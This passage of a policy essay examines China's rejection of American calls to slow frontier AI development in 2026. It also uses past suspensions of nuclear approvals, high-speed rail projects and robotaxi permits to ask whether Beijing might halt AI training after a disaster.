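Two days later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (People's Daily, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

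Chinese officials still acknowledged the risks. That same weekend, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) noted an essay in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI. Chen began with political security, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development.

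The official alternative to slowing down is technical controls on what AI systems may do. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes Beijing's work on safety standards for AI agents, intended to keep autonomous systems controllable while companies keep improving them. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on the day the foreign ministry answered Amodei. According to SCSP, the CAC's latest framework lists losing control of AI and AI helping to create biological threats as dangers.

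SCSP argues that China's AI debate is about control and speed, while the American one is about safety and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC mostly want control over information and social order. The state planning agency and MIIT want companies and the public to adopt AI quickly. The government aims for more than 70 percent to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The two camps overlap, since MIIT also signed the labelling rules, and both answer to the Party leadership. A smaller group of scientists worries about catastrophic risks but has much less authority.

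When Xi visited Washington in late September, he said that AI must remain under human control. The White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down. President Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

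The Chinese refusal is hard to interpret because Amodei had combined the slowdown with chip restrictions that no Chinese government would accept. But Gao Wen, a scientist on China's national advisory committee for AI, objected to the slowdown itself. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and argued that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao advises the government and doesn't set its policy, but his view is close to the official one.

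### Before and after a disaster

A refusal to slow down before a disaster may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do after one. Fukushima is the best example. Chinese officials first said that the accident would not affect the country's nuclear plans, but the State Council suspended new approvals on the fifth day.

The State Council also halted new high-speed rail projects after the Wenzhou crash, and officials froze robotaxi permits in 2026 while the government was promoting the industry. In all of these industries, officials took their first action quickly despite the government's enthusiasm. Regulators were generally lenient towards AI in 2019, during what the Carnegie Endowment's study calls an era of minimal regulation, but they still quickly summoned Zao's owner.

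Officials' enthusiasm for a technology seems to affect how much they restrict it and for how long. They left existing reactors, trains and rival robotaxi fleets running, and all three industries later resumed their expansion. The nuclear suspension lasted 588 days, compared with at most four months for robotaxis, a technology in which China competes directly with the United States. The difference in harm explains some of that gap, and the rivalry probably explains some too.

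None of these cases shows whether Beijing would stop companies from training more powerful models. Stopping new reactors slowed China's growth somewhat but gave no rival a lead, while a halt to training could let American companies pull ahead. That makes a long halt less likely, especially if China acted alone. A short halt after a deadly incident would be easier to reconcile with the official position. Gao objected to holding AI back "simply because of one concern or another", and officials could easily argue that a disaster was more than a concern.
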